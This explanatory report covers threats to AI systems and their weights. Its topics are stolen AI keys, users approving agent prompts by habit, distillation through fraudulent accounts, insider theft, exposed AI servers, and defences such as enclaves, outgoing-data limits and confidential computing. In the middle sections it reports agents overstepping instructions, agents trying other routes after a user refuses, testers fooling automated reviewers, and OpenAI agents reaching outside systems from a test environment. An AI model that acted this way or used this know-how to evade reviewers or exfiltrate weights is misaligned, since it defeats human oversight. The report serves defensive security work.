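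In November 2026, attackers stole such keys in bulk. The security firm CloudSEK found that they had broken into more than 19,000 servers in ten days, according to TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*. They took at least 50,000 credentials, including 2,989 for AI services such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Gemini. CloudSEK named the campaign React2Keys after React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software that lets an outsider run code on a server without logging in.

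Mint's *Hackers steal over 50,000 AI, cloud, access keys in 10 days* (2026) reports that the attackers checked six of the public logs that record every new website security certificate every three minutes, so they could find new websites within minutes. Their software tested each site for the flaw, copied the secrets from any vulnerable server, tried them out and ranked them by value. The attackers then used stolen Claude Code, Codex and Gemini accounts, along with stolen cloud accounts, to look for more victims. They also kept AI keys that had run out of credit, in case the owners topped them up.

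Earlier campaigns that exploited the same flaw were much smaller. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10608* describes one that compromised at least 766 machines. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes another that scanned millions of targets and broke into more than 900. CloudSEK's count comes from the attackers' own log. One organisation can own many of the servers, and Clubic's *En dix jours, un pirate dérobe plus de 50 000 identifiants* puts the number of organisations at more than 400.

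A fix for React2Shell had been available since December 2025, but installing it doesn't disable credentials that were already stolen. As Clubic explains, these work until their owner revokes them or they expire, and the attacker had also added his own login key to the machines he broke into. If a company replaces its credentials before removing that key, he may be able to steal the new ones too.

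SentinelOne's *The Convergence of Cloud Secrets & AI Risk* recommends that companies issue AI keys centrally instead of letting employees use personal ones, give each key as few permissions as possible, replace keys regularly and watch for unusual use. These measures limit the damage more than they prevent the theft. If a company replaces a key every 30 days and a thief steals it at a random moment, the thief has 15 days on average to use it, longer than the whole React2Keys campaign lasted. Monitoring is also difficult when the owner runs coding agents day and night, because a thief's use can look much the same.

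Other attackers trick users into installing malware. The security vendor JetStream Security describes a case from May 2026 in *LLM Keys Are Being Targeted. Are You Protected?* (2026). An employee asked Google's AI how to update Claude's command-line tools, and the search led to malware that steals AI keys. Only 3 of 93 antivirus products flagged the file at the time.

Malicious browser extensions with permission to read web pages can copy a user's conversations with a chatbot, and some can also copy the token that keeps the user logged in. A company can allow only extensions and tools that it has checked, but this fails if the maker of an approved extension sells it to a criminal, or if employees work on their own laptops.

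### Approving by habit

Many agents ask the user for permission before they run a command that could do damage. This check works only if the user reads each request carefully, and it is often the last chance for a person to stop a harmful command, whether the command comes from the agent's mistake or from text that an attacker planted for the agent to read.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. But when Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time.

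A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all commands. To measure how carefully reviewers read, somebody has to plant a dangerous command and see whether they catch it.

Anthropic measured how often people refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which a second AI model reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

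Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in a test environment where a bad command couldn't harm them, and developers may take more care with their own projects. But low stakes can't easily explain why the testers became less vigilant during the session, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

Other evidence points to fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had turned the prompts off or approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Software practitioners interviewed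 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time.

Users also write rules that bypass the permission prompts. Nearly half of active Claude Code command-line users had created a rule that automatically allowed some commands, and most of these rules were broad enough to let almost any code run. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, allowed every command that began with "python". One configuration file always allowed the agent to start a second agent that had no restrictions.

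*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether rules work better when people write them in advance and in plain language. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately, one relied on automated review, and one first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

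Yan's figures imply that about 40% of the unrequested actions went ahead with separate approvals, about 46% with automated review and about 60% with standing rules. The people who wrote standing rules chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent asked. They then approved most of what it asked for. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but this did not make people more careful.

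Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers when they approved actions one by one, and automated review was no more accurate than they were. Differences in study design probably explain much of the gap. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day were out of bounds, and participants had practised on examples of each kind beforehand. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is closer to daily work with a coding agent. People seem able to judge such requests when they expect problems, but they seem to stop checking when problems are rare.

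Automated review can also miss dangerous actions. Anthropic's reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue it into a wrong decision. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of Claude Code overstepping its instructions, the reviewer still missed 17%. In most of those misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Outside testers at Apollo Research later attacked the reviewer with synthetic cases, and improvements cut its miss rate on these from 12% to 7%.

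The reviewer's clearer benefit is that it spares users most interruptions. In OpenAI's illustration of its internal use, Codex takes 10,000 actions, and 9,280 of them stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer examines the other 720 and refuses seven. The agent finds a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asks the user in the other three, instead of the 720 times it would have asked without the reviewer. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect such a system ever to offer firm guarantees.

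An agent with access to anything valuable should do routine work in a sandbox, an automated reviewer should check any action that reaches outside it, and a person should decide only on the few irreversible actions. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. The approval request should state the consequence, such as "this deletes the customer database", because few people can work that out from a line of code. A refusal must also cover every other way of doing the same thing, because agents tend to try another way after a user says no.

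### Customers who copy the model

Developers often distil their own models by training a smaller, cheaper model on the larger one's answers. A competitor can do the same with somebody else's model by becoming a customer, without access to the weights or the developer's building. The copy won't match the original in every respect, and Anthropic argues that it is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

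Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 exchanges per account. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, which relays Bloomberg's account of Anthropic's September report, says that Moonshot alone had more than 23 million exchanges between May and July through 5,380 accounts, or about 4,300 per account.

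Anthropic also accused Moonshot of forwarding questions from users of its own chatbot, Kimi, to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot allegedly relayed nearly 300,000 requests this way in ten days and used the exchanges as training data. If the requests were spread evenly over all 5,380 accounts, each account would have sent fewer than six a day. The questions also came from real users, so they would not look like prompts written to train a model.

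A developer can therefore rarely recognise a distiller from a single account. It has to look for groups of accounts that share payment details or network addresses, send similar requests at similar times, or switch to a new model together. Requests that try to make the model write out its hidden reasoning are another clue, because that reasoning is especially useful for training. Once it has found a group, the developer can close the accounts and require stronger proof of identity from new customers.

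The accused companies have ways around these measures, according to a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes a grey market of "transfer stations", or proxies that hide where a request comes from, and resellers that strip out information about the user. If a developer blocks one path, the software automatically switches to another. The companies also test the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures. They spread their requests over several providers, so each provider sees only part of the campaign. Developers would probably have to share information about suspicious accounts to see the rest.

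Attackers who buy conversations from third parties don't need fraudulent accounts. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company SenseTime trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. The original conversations may come from ordinary paying customers asking ordinary questions. The copying happens later, on a computer the developer can't see, so the developer's own records may show nothing unusual. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, while these purchases remain elusive. A developer can forbid resale in its terms and pursue the vendors it discovers, but it can't close accounts it has no reason to suspect.

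China's government has responded by threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models, Martindale reports, but this doesn't address whether the accounts existed. The counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused and is the only party that can examine its logs. Some of its evidence would still be hard to explain innocently. It says questions from Kimi users arrived on its servers, including one from a person it thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who asked whether a man tracked across hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally.

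How much the copying matters is less certain. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say it takes place "likely with Chinese government awareness". A large number of exchanges shows that a company tried to learn from Claude, but not how much of its model's ability came from Claude. Estimating that would require comparing models trained with and without the copied answers, which only the accused companies could easily do.

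Stopping distillation also has drawbacks for honest customers. Identity checks exclude people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Hiding the model's reasoning makes its mistakes harder to spot. A developer that searches for distillers has to examine its customers' traffic. The Kimi users did not know their questions were going to an American company.

### Employees, contractors and false applicants

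Staff can reach things that customers can't, such as unreleased models, training code and sometimes the weights. An outsider may trick an employee into giving up a password (phishing), bribe one, threaten to reveal a secret or harm a relative, or get his own candidate hired. Contractors can be targeted in the same ways, and often work under another company's rules for hiring and equipment. An insider is someone who misuses legitimate access, willingly or under pressure.

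The clearest case of AI secrets theft proven in court is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the first indictment, he copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account over about a year, starting in May 2022. The files covered the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its models. He pasted the text into a notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He also had a colleague scan his badge at an office door so that he appeared to be at work in the United States while he was in China.

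Encryption and strong passwords would not have prevented this, because Ding was using his own login on his own laptop. The colleague's help with the badge shows how easily employees can defeat a control when they don't see the point of it. The files were research secrets, so the case doesn't prove that somebody could have taken a large model's weights the same way. Weight files are much bigger, and fewer people should be able to open them.

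Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, describes a filing that Anthropic made with the American securities regulator before the company went public. In it, Anthropic said that people had already tried to get jobs at the company under false identities and that it expected more attempts. It also warned that states and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. Constantin, who draws on a Financial Times investigation, also mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room and a Russian charged with stalking staff of Palantir, an American software company.

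AI developers have responded by hiring people with experience of espionage. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has run its corporate security since August 2025. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on its board. Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence agencies to monitor its own staff, and a former deputy director of the CIA sits on its national security advisory council. These people know how foreign services recruit, but the agencies they come from could rely on government clearances and classified files, which private companies don't have. Companies can also restrict physical access. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

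### Making one person's access less dangerous

The usual first step is to make logins harder to steal. A hardware security key is a small device that holds a secret and never releases it. When an employee logs in, the website sends a random number, and the device signs it together with the address of the site the employee is visiting. If an email lures the employee to a fake login page that passes along the real site's request, the signature contains the fake address and the real site rejects it.

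Attackers respond by waiting until the user has logged in, then using malware on the laptop to copy the session token that the website issues. They can also call the help desk and persuade staff that they are a user who has lost a device and needs to register a new one. Companies therefore also make tokens expire quickly, for example after an hour. This makes a single stolen token less useful, but it doesn't stop an insider, and an attacker who still controls the laptop can copy each new token. Short-lived tokens work best when they are valid only on machines that the company has checked, and when help-desk staff can't replace a key based on a phone call alone.

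Against insiders, the simplest measure is to give fewer people access. Suppose that each person with access has a 0.5% chance per year of becoming a thief or falling under an attacker's control, independently of the others (an invented figure). If n people have access and any one of them can copy the weights, the chance of a compromise within the year is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. Two-person approval, also called dual authorisation, requires a second person to agree. An attacker then needs at least two compromised people, and the chance falls to

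1 − 0.995ⁿ − n × 0.005 × 0.995ⁿ⁻¹.

| People with access (invented example) | One compromised person is enough | Two are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 96.0% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 9.0% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.4% |

Two-person approval hardly helps when a thousand people can take part, because at least two of them will probably be compromised. With 100 people, it reduces the risk to about what 20 people would pose if each could act alone. It therefore works best combined with limits on how many people can take part.

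The last column assumes that an honest second person always refuses a bad request. If that person approves by habit, most of the benefit disappears. Suppose second approvers catch only 13.6% of bad requests, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. With 20 people, the risk would then fall only from 9.5% to about 8.3%. People who approve the export of a model's weights would surely be more careful than that, especially if they see such requests once a month. But if a company requires two approvals for everything, people will approve by habit, so it should reserve the procedure for rare and serious actions, such as copying weights or using the keys that protect them.

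In their draft standard for withstanding attacks by leading states, Thiergart and colleagues require two-person approval for such operations. They want software to enforce it, for instance by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person's part works alone. At least one of the two must come from the small group with the highest internal clearance. Only members of this group may enter the most protected rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The government guidance behind the draft suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. It also warns that waiting for a second person can be dangerous in an emergency, which is the reason for "break glass" access that bypasses the second approval. A company that allows such access should at least make every use trigger an alarm.

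The draft assigns each position one of five sensitivity levels, which determines how closely the person in it is vetted. The levels run from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for those who look after the weights.

| Level | Checks before access | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Detailed disclosure form and background checks | Standard confidentiality agreement, acceptance of monitoring |
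| SenL-3 | The same form, with deeper checks | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also verified interviews with the person and their references | Two-person approval, notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4 | Special rules for handling weights, restrictions after leaving the company |

The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and whenever monitoring turns up something worrying. The repeat checks are meant to catch people who were trustworthy when they joined but have since come under pressure. The company also assigns a level to outside developers who work on critical components, so they are checked too.

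Vetting is most likely to fail against people sent by a leading state. The disclosure form is modeled on the US government's form for security clearances, but a private company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully consult. An intelligence service can invent a past that passes this check, or recruit someone whose past is real. The draft acknowledges this weakness and gives it as a reason for two-person approval, which still works when vetting has missed one person.

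### Privacy, openness and foreign-born staff

Monitoring employees is intrusive, and the most informative signs are often the most personal. Government guidance says that some insider crimes follow long-running resentment or conflicts with colleagues, which makes personnel records valuable to investigators. It also says that using these records raises significant privacy concerns and requires involving lawyers. Employees who know that their company treats complaints as warning signs may stop complaining. The company could then lose early warning of real insider threats, as well as criticism about the safety of its models. Companies can reduce this problem by monitoring access to the model weights very closely and limiting other monitoring to a minimum.

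Researchers also object that closed buildings and need-to-know rules keep ideas from people who could use them. This objection is much weaker for the weights, because most researchers can use them without being able to copy them. A company can therefore protect the weights strictly without closing off most of its research.

Suspicion of foreign-born staff is harder to resolve, because governments do put pressure on people through relatives at home. A rule that employees must report foreign contacts affects someone who phones her parents in Shanghai every week far more than someone with no family abroad. Thiergart and colleagues' open questions include how to set fair screening standards for people who aren't American citizens and how far a company can monitor staff in states that restrict monitoring.

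Relying on suspicion would mostly single out innocent people when spies are rare. Suppose that 2 of a company's 2,000 employees are spies, and that a screening method flags 90% of spies and 5% of everyone else (again, invented figures). It would flag about 100 innocent people, and fewer than one in fifty of the people flagged would be a spy. Using nationality as the test would do worse at many AI developers, because so many of their researchers come from abroad, and it would miss a native-born employee who spies for money. Ding's conviction doesn't change this, since one case cannot show how common such thefts are in any group.

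A fairer approach is to base scrutiny on what a job gives access to, as the draft does by assigning levels to positions, and to apply two-person approval to everyone who holds such a job. Employees with family in a country whose government threatens them also need someone at the company they can tell without losing their job. If reporting a threat would end their career, they may hide it, and the foreign service can then also blackmail them by threatening to reveal that they hid it.

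## Attacks through the machines and services around the model

A company needs a lot of ordinary software to deploy a model, and an attacker who can't fool or bribe its staff can look for a flaw in that software instead. Most of these flaws have little to do with AI. Strangers can get into a server that requires no password, even if the company has encrypted its weights and vetted its employees.

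### What runs next to a model

A model runs on an inference server, and many companies put a gateway in front of it. The gateway forwards each request from the company's applications to a suitable model and holds the keys for all the models it can reach. Logs record requests and answers, often including whatever customers typed. Experiment trackers store settings, results and sometimes model files from training runs. Engineers use orchestration platforms to build agents and connect them to tools, increasingly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to find and call tools. Much of this runs on rented cloud machines, where permissions determine which machine may read which files. Companies also connect these systems to business services, such as customer databases and mailboxes.

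*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026) describes how faults in these programs cause harm. If an inference server has no authentication (it doesn't check who is asking), a stranger can use the owner's expensive processors and copy or tamper with the models. Some workflow tools include a step that executes code, so without authentication they let a stranger run any program on the machine. A web server may also hand out a configuration file by mistake, which can reveal the company's AI keys and the addresses of its internal AI systems. Encrypting the stored weights doesn't help in these cases, because the inference server has already decrypted them to use them.

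Security teams can easily overlook such programs. A scanner identifies software by comparing the software's responses with a database of known products, and many AI tools are too new to be in it. The scanner then checks whether the version number falls in a range known to be vulnerable. This check fails with projects that number their builds "b7824" or label every new release "latest". Yang and colleagues at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, have built a free scanner with rules for more than 75 AI components. They naturally stress the weaknesses of older tools, but a company that relies on a general scanner should at least check which AI products it can identify.

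### AI services left open on the internet

Ollama is a popular free program that runs language models on the user's own computer. According to *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), the program has no built-in authentication, so anyone who can reach it over the network can use its models, copy or delete them, and load new ones. A fresh installation accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet.

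In a survey with Censys, a company that scans the internet, SentinelLABS found 175,108 publicly exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries (*Silent Brothers*). The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026) reports that more than 48% of them advertised tool-calling. On those hosts, a stranger may be able to run code or reach other systems through the model. On 201 hosts, the instructions given to the model removed its safety guardrails.

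Some of the 175,108 hosts were on home connections, so they can't all be put down to careless companies. The survey combined 7.23 million observations, so fewer hosts may have been open at any one time. Ollama mostly runs models whose weights anyone can download, so attackers usually gain computing power and access to whatever the tools can reach, rather than a secret model.

Other surveys covered more kinds of software. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, a login check that the web server makes before it answers. Some of the others may have had their own login page, so fewer than 98% may have been open to everyone. The security firm Intruder examined a million exposed services and found many installations without authentication because the software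 ships with it turned off (*We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services*, The Hacker News, 2026). Some chatbots exposed users' conversations, and some exposed their API keys in readable form.

Intruder also found more than 90 agent platforms open to anyone, in sectors including government, marketing and finance. One ran on Flowise, a tool for building agents. Flowise hid the stored passwords, but an attacker could still use the tools that were already logged in with them. Intruder and Mysterium both sell security products and gain from alarming results, although their main finding is consistent with Ollama's documented design.

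Censys found that the amount of AI infrastructure exposed on the internet rose 63% in nine months (Sabin, 2026, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*). At that pace it doubles in about 13 months. Exposure of industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps and power stations, rose only 4% (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds*). Some of the AI growth must be deliberate, since a public service has to be reachable. But a security team that checks its addresses once a year will miss many new systems.

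Attackers are looking for these systems. The security firm GreyNoise set up decoys that looked like exposed AI servers and recorded more than 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hackers targeted top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*. In one campaign, two internet addresses sent tens of thousands of simple requests, such as how many states there are in the US. The attackers used the answers to identify the model behind each server without setting off alarms. Another security firm, Wiz, used decoys that imitated MCP servers and LiteLLM gateways. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that attackers stole credentials from them, ran commands and tried to mine cryptocurrency. Gateways are especially attractive targets because they hold keys for many models.

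Criminals also resell the access. In a scheme that researchers at Pillar Security named Operation Bizarre Bazaar, one part searched for AI services that required no authentication, another tested the quality of their answers, and a third sold access at a discount through a website. The owner of each server paid the bill. If a buyer used the server to write malware, the requests would also appear to come from its owner.

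A company should scan its own addresses from outside, put a login in front of every AI service and keep management pages off the internet. It should also let each server read only the files it needs, so that a break-in at the experiment tracker doesn't expose the model weights. These steps are simple, but knowing which services exist is hard, because a single engineer can install one in minutes without telling the security team.

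### Tokens that connect one service to another

When a company lets an outside chatbot read its customer database, the database issues a token that the chatbot's maker stores and presents with each request. The token often works for months, and using it requires no password or security key. Anyone who steals it from the chatbot's maker can therefore read the database without going through the company's login protections.

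This happened in August 2025 to customers of Drift, an AI chat tool for company websites sold by the American firm Salesloft. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers used stolen Drift tokens between 8 and 18 August to copy data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which hosts customer databases. They then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys. Google said more than 700 organisations may have been affected. Salesloft's investigation found that the attackers had access to its account at GitHub, a code-hosting service, between March and June, and then reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens there.

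Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was one of the victims. It searched the stolen data and found 104 of its own API tokens, which it replaced. Such secrets get into customer databases because people paste them into support requests. For an AI developer, the stolen secret could be the key to its cloud storage.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all the Drift tokens on 20 August. This cut off access to the databases, but each victim still had to find and replace any passwords in the copied data. A company can reduce the damage beforehand by limiting what each token can read, so that a chatbot that books sales meetings can't read support requests, for example. It can also accept each token only from the supplier's known addresses and delete it once the connection is no longer used.

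### Fewer copies and narrower access

A company can't expect to find every fault in the surrounding software, so it also has to make the weights hard to steal for someone already inside. RAND's plan starts by limiting the number of copies. In May 2025, Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops. RAND's SL2 prohibits this and requires the company to prevent untracked copies or search for them regularly. At SL3, the weights are kept in a few centrally managed places, on machines used for nothing else and not shared with other organisations. Making another full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive.

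The company then restricts what people can do with the copies that remain. RAND offers three ways to do this at SL3, for different kinds of work:

| Way of working with the weights | What a user can do | What prevents copying |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed interface | Send text and receive answers, or fine-tune the model through fixed functions | Security staff have checked that the functions are hard to abuse |
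| Server with limited output | Run any code on the weights | Only a small amount of data can leave |
| Isolated room | Run any code and see unlimited output | No network connection, and no devices may enter or leave |

RAND would allow up to 100 people to use the server with limited output, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to make copies. Customers use the reviewed interface indirectly whenever they ask the model a question.

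A reviewed interface is hard to build because functions that look harmless can leak the weights. If a function returns a single weight, an attacker can call it repeatedly until he has them all. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further, usually lets a researcher choose the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors. An engineer who could pick any formula could use the scores to work out the weights. RAND points out that popular software for finding errors in models and studying their inner workings gives full access to the weights, so it meets none of the three conditions, and researchers would have to change their tools as well as their habits.

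From SL4 up, hardware has to enforce these limits. Every connection to the outside goes through simple, specialised chips that can pass on a request for an answer but can't run arbitrary programs. Engineers remove cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi parts from the machines and fill unused USB ports with glue. For SL5, RAND proposes a sealed device that stores the weights, answers questions and allows limited fine-tuning but has no function for exporting the weights. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, already keep their most valuable keys in devices of this kind. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device for AI models, and many of them would have to work together at high speed.

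### Enclaves for the weights

The attacker may be the AI system itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI's own agents reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from an internal test environment through shared infrastructure. The paper argues for treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and for enforcing limits from outside the model. Training the model to behave well is still useful, but these limits don't depend on that training.

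The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues applies this kind of separation to a whole company. Its SL5 Network, where staff develop and use the most advanced models, has no connection to any outside network. Inside it, smaller areas called Weight Enclaves hold the weights and the systems that need to read them directly, such as those that train models and answer questions. Only software the company has tested and signed can run there, and nobody may write and try out code on the spot.

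Experiments therefore have to run outside the enclave. If a model writes code to test a research idea, the code runs in a confined environment in the wider SL5 Network, never on the machines that hold the model's weights. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how much physical distance this takes. An enclave might need its own rack, room or building.

### Limits on outgoing data

An enclave still has to send out answers, and an attacker could hide pieces of the weights among them. The draft therefore puts a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. The limit works even if nobody notices the theft, because large models take a long time to send over a slow connection. Two terabytes are 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so the transfer takes

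1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes, at 10 gigabits a second, and

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁶ = 16 million seconds, or about 185 days, at 1 megabit a second.

At the higher speed, a theft can be finished while the security team is at lunch. At the lower speed, the team has half a year to notice, but nearly four terabytes can still get out each year, or almost two complete copies.

The draft gives no figure for its limit and lists the right threshold as an open question, but RAND gives examples. At SL3, code running on the weights might be limited to returning less than 1% of their size per year. At SL4, a possible limit for all network connections together is 5% per year. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network in any form.

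But a thief may not need the whole file. Models work reasonably well when each weight is rounded to 4 bits, so if the original uses 16 bits per weight, a quarter of the data is enough. Many large models also consist of partly separate "experts", and some of these experts might be dangerous even without the rest. RAND therefore advises assuming that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size. The table shows how long each limit would delay the theft of a two-terabyte model.

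| Limit on outgoing data | Whole file (2 TB) | 4-bit copy (500 GB) | A tenth of the file (200 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days | 19 days |
| 50 GB a month (RAND's SL5 example) | 40 months | 10 months | 4 months |
| 5% of the file a year (SL4 example) | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the file a year (SL3 example) | 100 years | 25 years | 10 years |

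The SL5 example is looser than the SL4 one for a model of this size because it is a fixed amount, and the two would match for a 12-terabyte model. But RAND means the SL5 example for a network with no outside connection, where several people must approve every removal of data. To get 20 years of delay on the cautious assumption, a company would have to limit outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a year, or about 2.5 kilobits a second.

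Several small allowances can also add up to a large one. RAND suggests that up to 50 researchers might each receive a quota of one gigabyte a month. A thief with one account would need 167 years to copy two terabytes, while a thief who controlled all 50 could take 600 gigabytes in a year, more than the size of a 4-bit copy. Similarly, an attacker inside ten enclaves that each let out 5% of the weights a year could take a different part from each and have half the weights in a year. Companies should therefore set one combined limit on the data leaving all copies.

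RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful for preventing theft and barely affected legitimate work. Others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work.

Part of this disagreement may come from different uses of a model. RAND estimates that a person can't read more than about 100 bits a second. At that rate, its example of a server that returns 400 kilobytes an hour would keep about nine people reading continuously, which is plenty for a small research group. But a public service running a two-terabyte model could return only about 3,200 bytes a second if its yearly output were limited to 5% of the model's size. At four bytes of text per token, that is about 800 tokens a second, enough for 16 customers who each receive 50 tokens a second. Compressing the text would help, but not enough for a service with millions of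 users.

The critics are also right that a limit on outgoing data can't stop every theft. It doesn't stop a thief who carries out a disk, and it does little to protect a research secret of a few lines. It also depends on the model being much larger than the output it has to send, so it would fail if small models became as capable as today's large ones. But within these conditions, it protects against an attacker who has defeated all the software, which few other measures do. The case for a limit seems strong for a model used only inside the company.

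Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to work within a tight limit. The company can move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. It can delete the model's written reasoning before sending an answer out, or send only a summary of the results. The protected model could also write a short plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside would carry out.

Training across several sites is much harder to reconcile with such limits. Data centres that share a training run have to keep their copies of the model in step by exchanging gradients, the corrections that training makes to the weights. These can be as large as the weights, so at 1 megabit a second, a single exchange for a two-terabyte model would take half a year. The draft confines each enclave to one building and forbids direct network links between enclaves. Anything above the limit has to travel on encrypted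 physical media. Carrying two terabytes by hand once a day averages 185 megabits a second, but the usual training methods exchange data far more often than that.

Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rule may make such training infeasible. They mention a speculative alternative, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which the sites exchange gradients on physical media once a day. They also ask whether an encrypted long-distance link could ever be safe from a leading state. For other traffic between buildings, the draft already requires two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. If experts came to trust such links for the weights too, the rule could be relaxed. Otherwise, a company that wants SL5 may have to train each model at a single site, which would need a very large supply of power.

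### Confidential computing

Encryption normally protects data in storage and on the network, but a computer has to decrypt the data to work with it. Anyone who controls the machine at that moment, such as a cloud provider's administrator or an intruder with the same powers, can read the model's weights from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts a protected area of its memory, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), with a key that never leaves the chip, so the operating system and the machine's administrator can read only encrypted data.

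The owner of the weights also needs to know that a remote machine really has such an area. The chip therefore measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key that can be traced to the manufacturer, a process called attestation. The owner checks the signature and sends the decryption key for the weights only if the chip is genuine and the software is the approved version.

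RAND found overwhelming agreement among its experts that confidential computing was an important next step for protecting weights, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. RAND says the trusted execution environment (TEE) must create the key to the weights itself and never release it. The TEE may run only signed code that security staff have examined, and that code may output nothing except the model's answers. If the inference server inside the TEE had a flaw, the TEE would still keep out the cloud administrator, but anyone who exploited the flaw could steal the weights. The TEE must also withstand physical attack, which RAND said the TEEs in AI chips did not.

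In October 2025, a group from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that exploits this last gap in recent server processors from Intel and AMD. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between the processor and a memory module and records the encrypted data passing through. The processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same result, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and work out secret keys, including keys that Intel's processors use for attestation.

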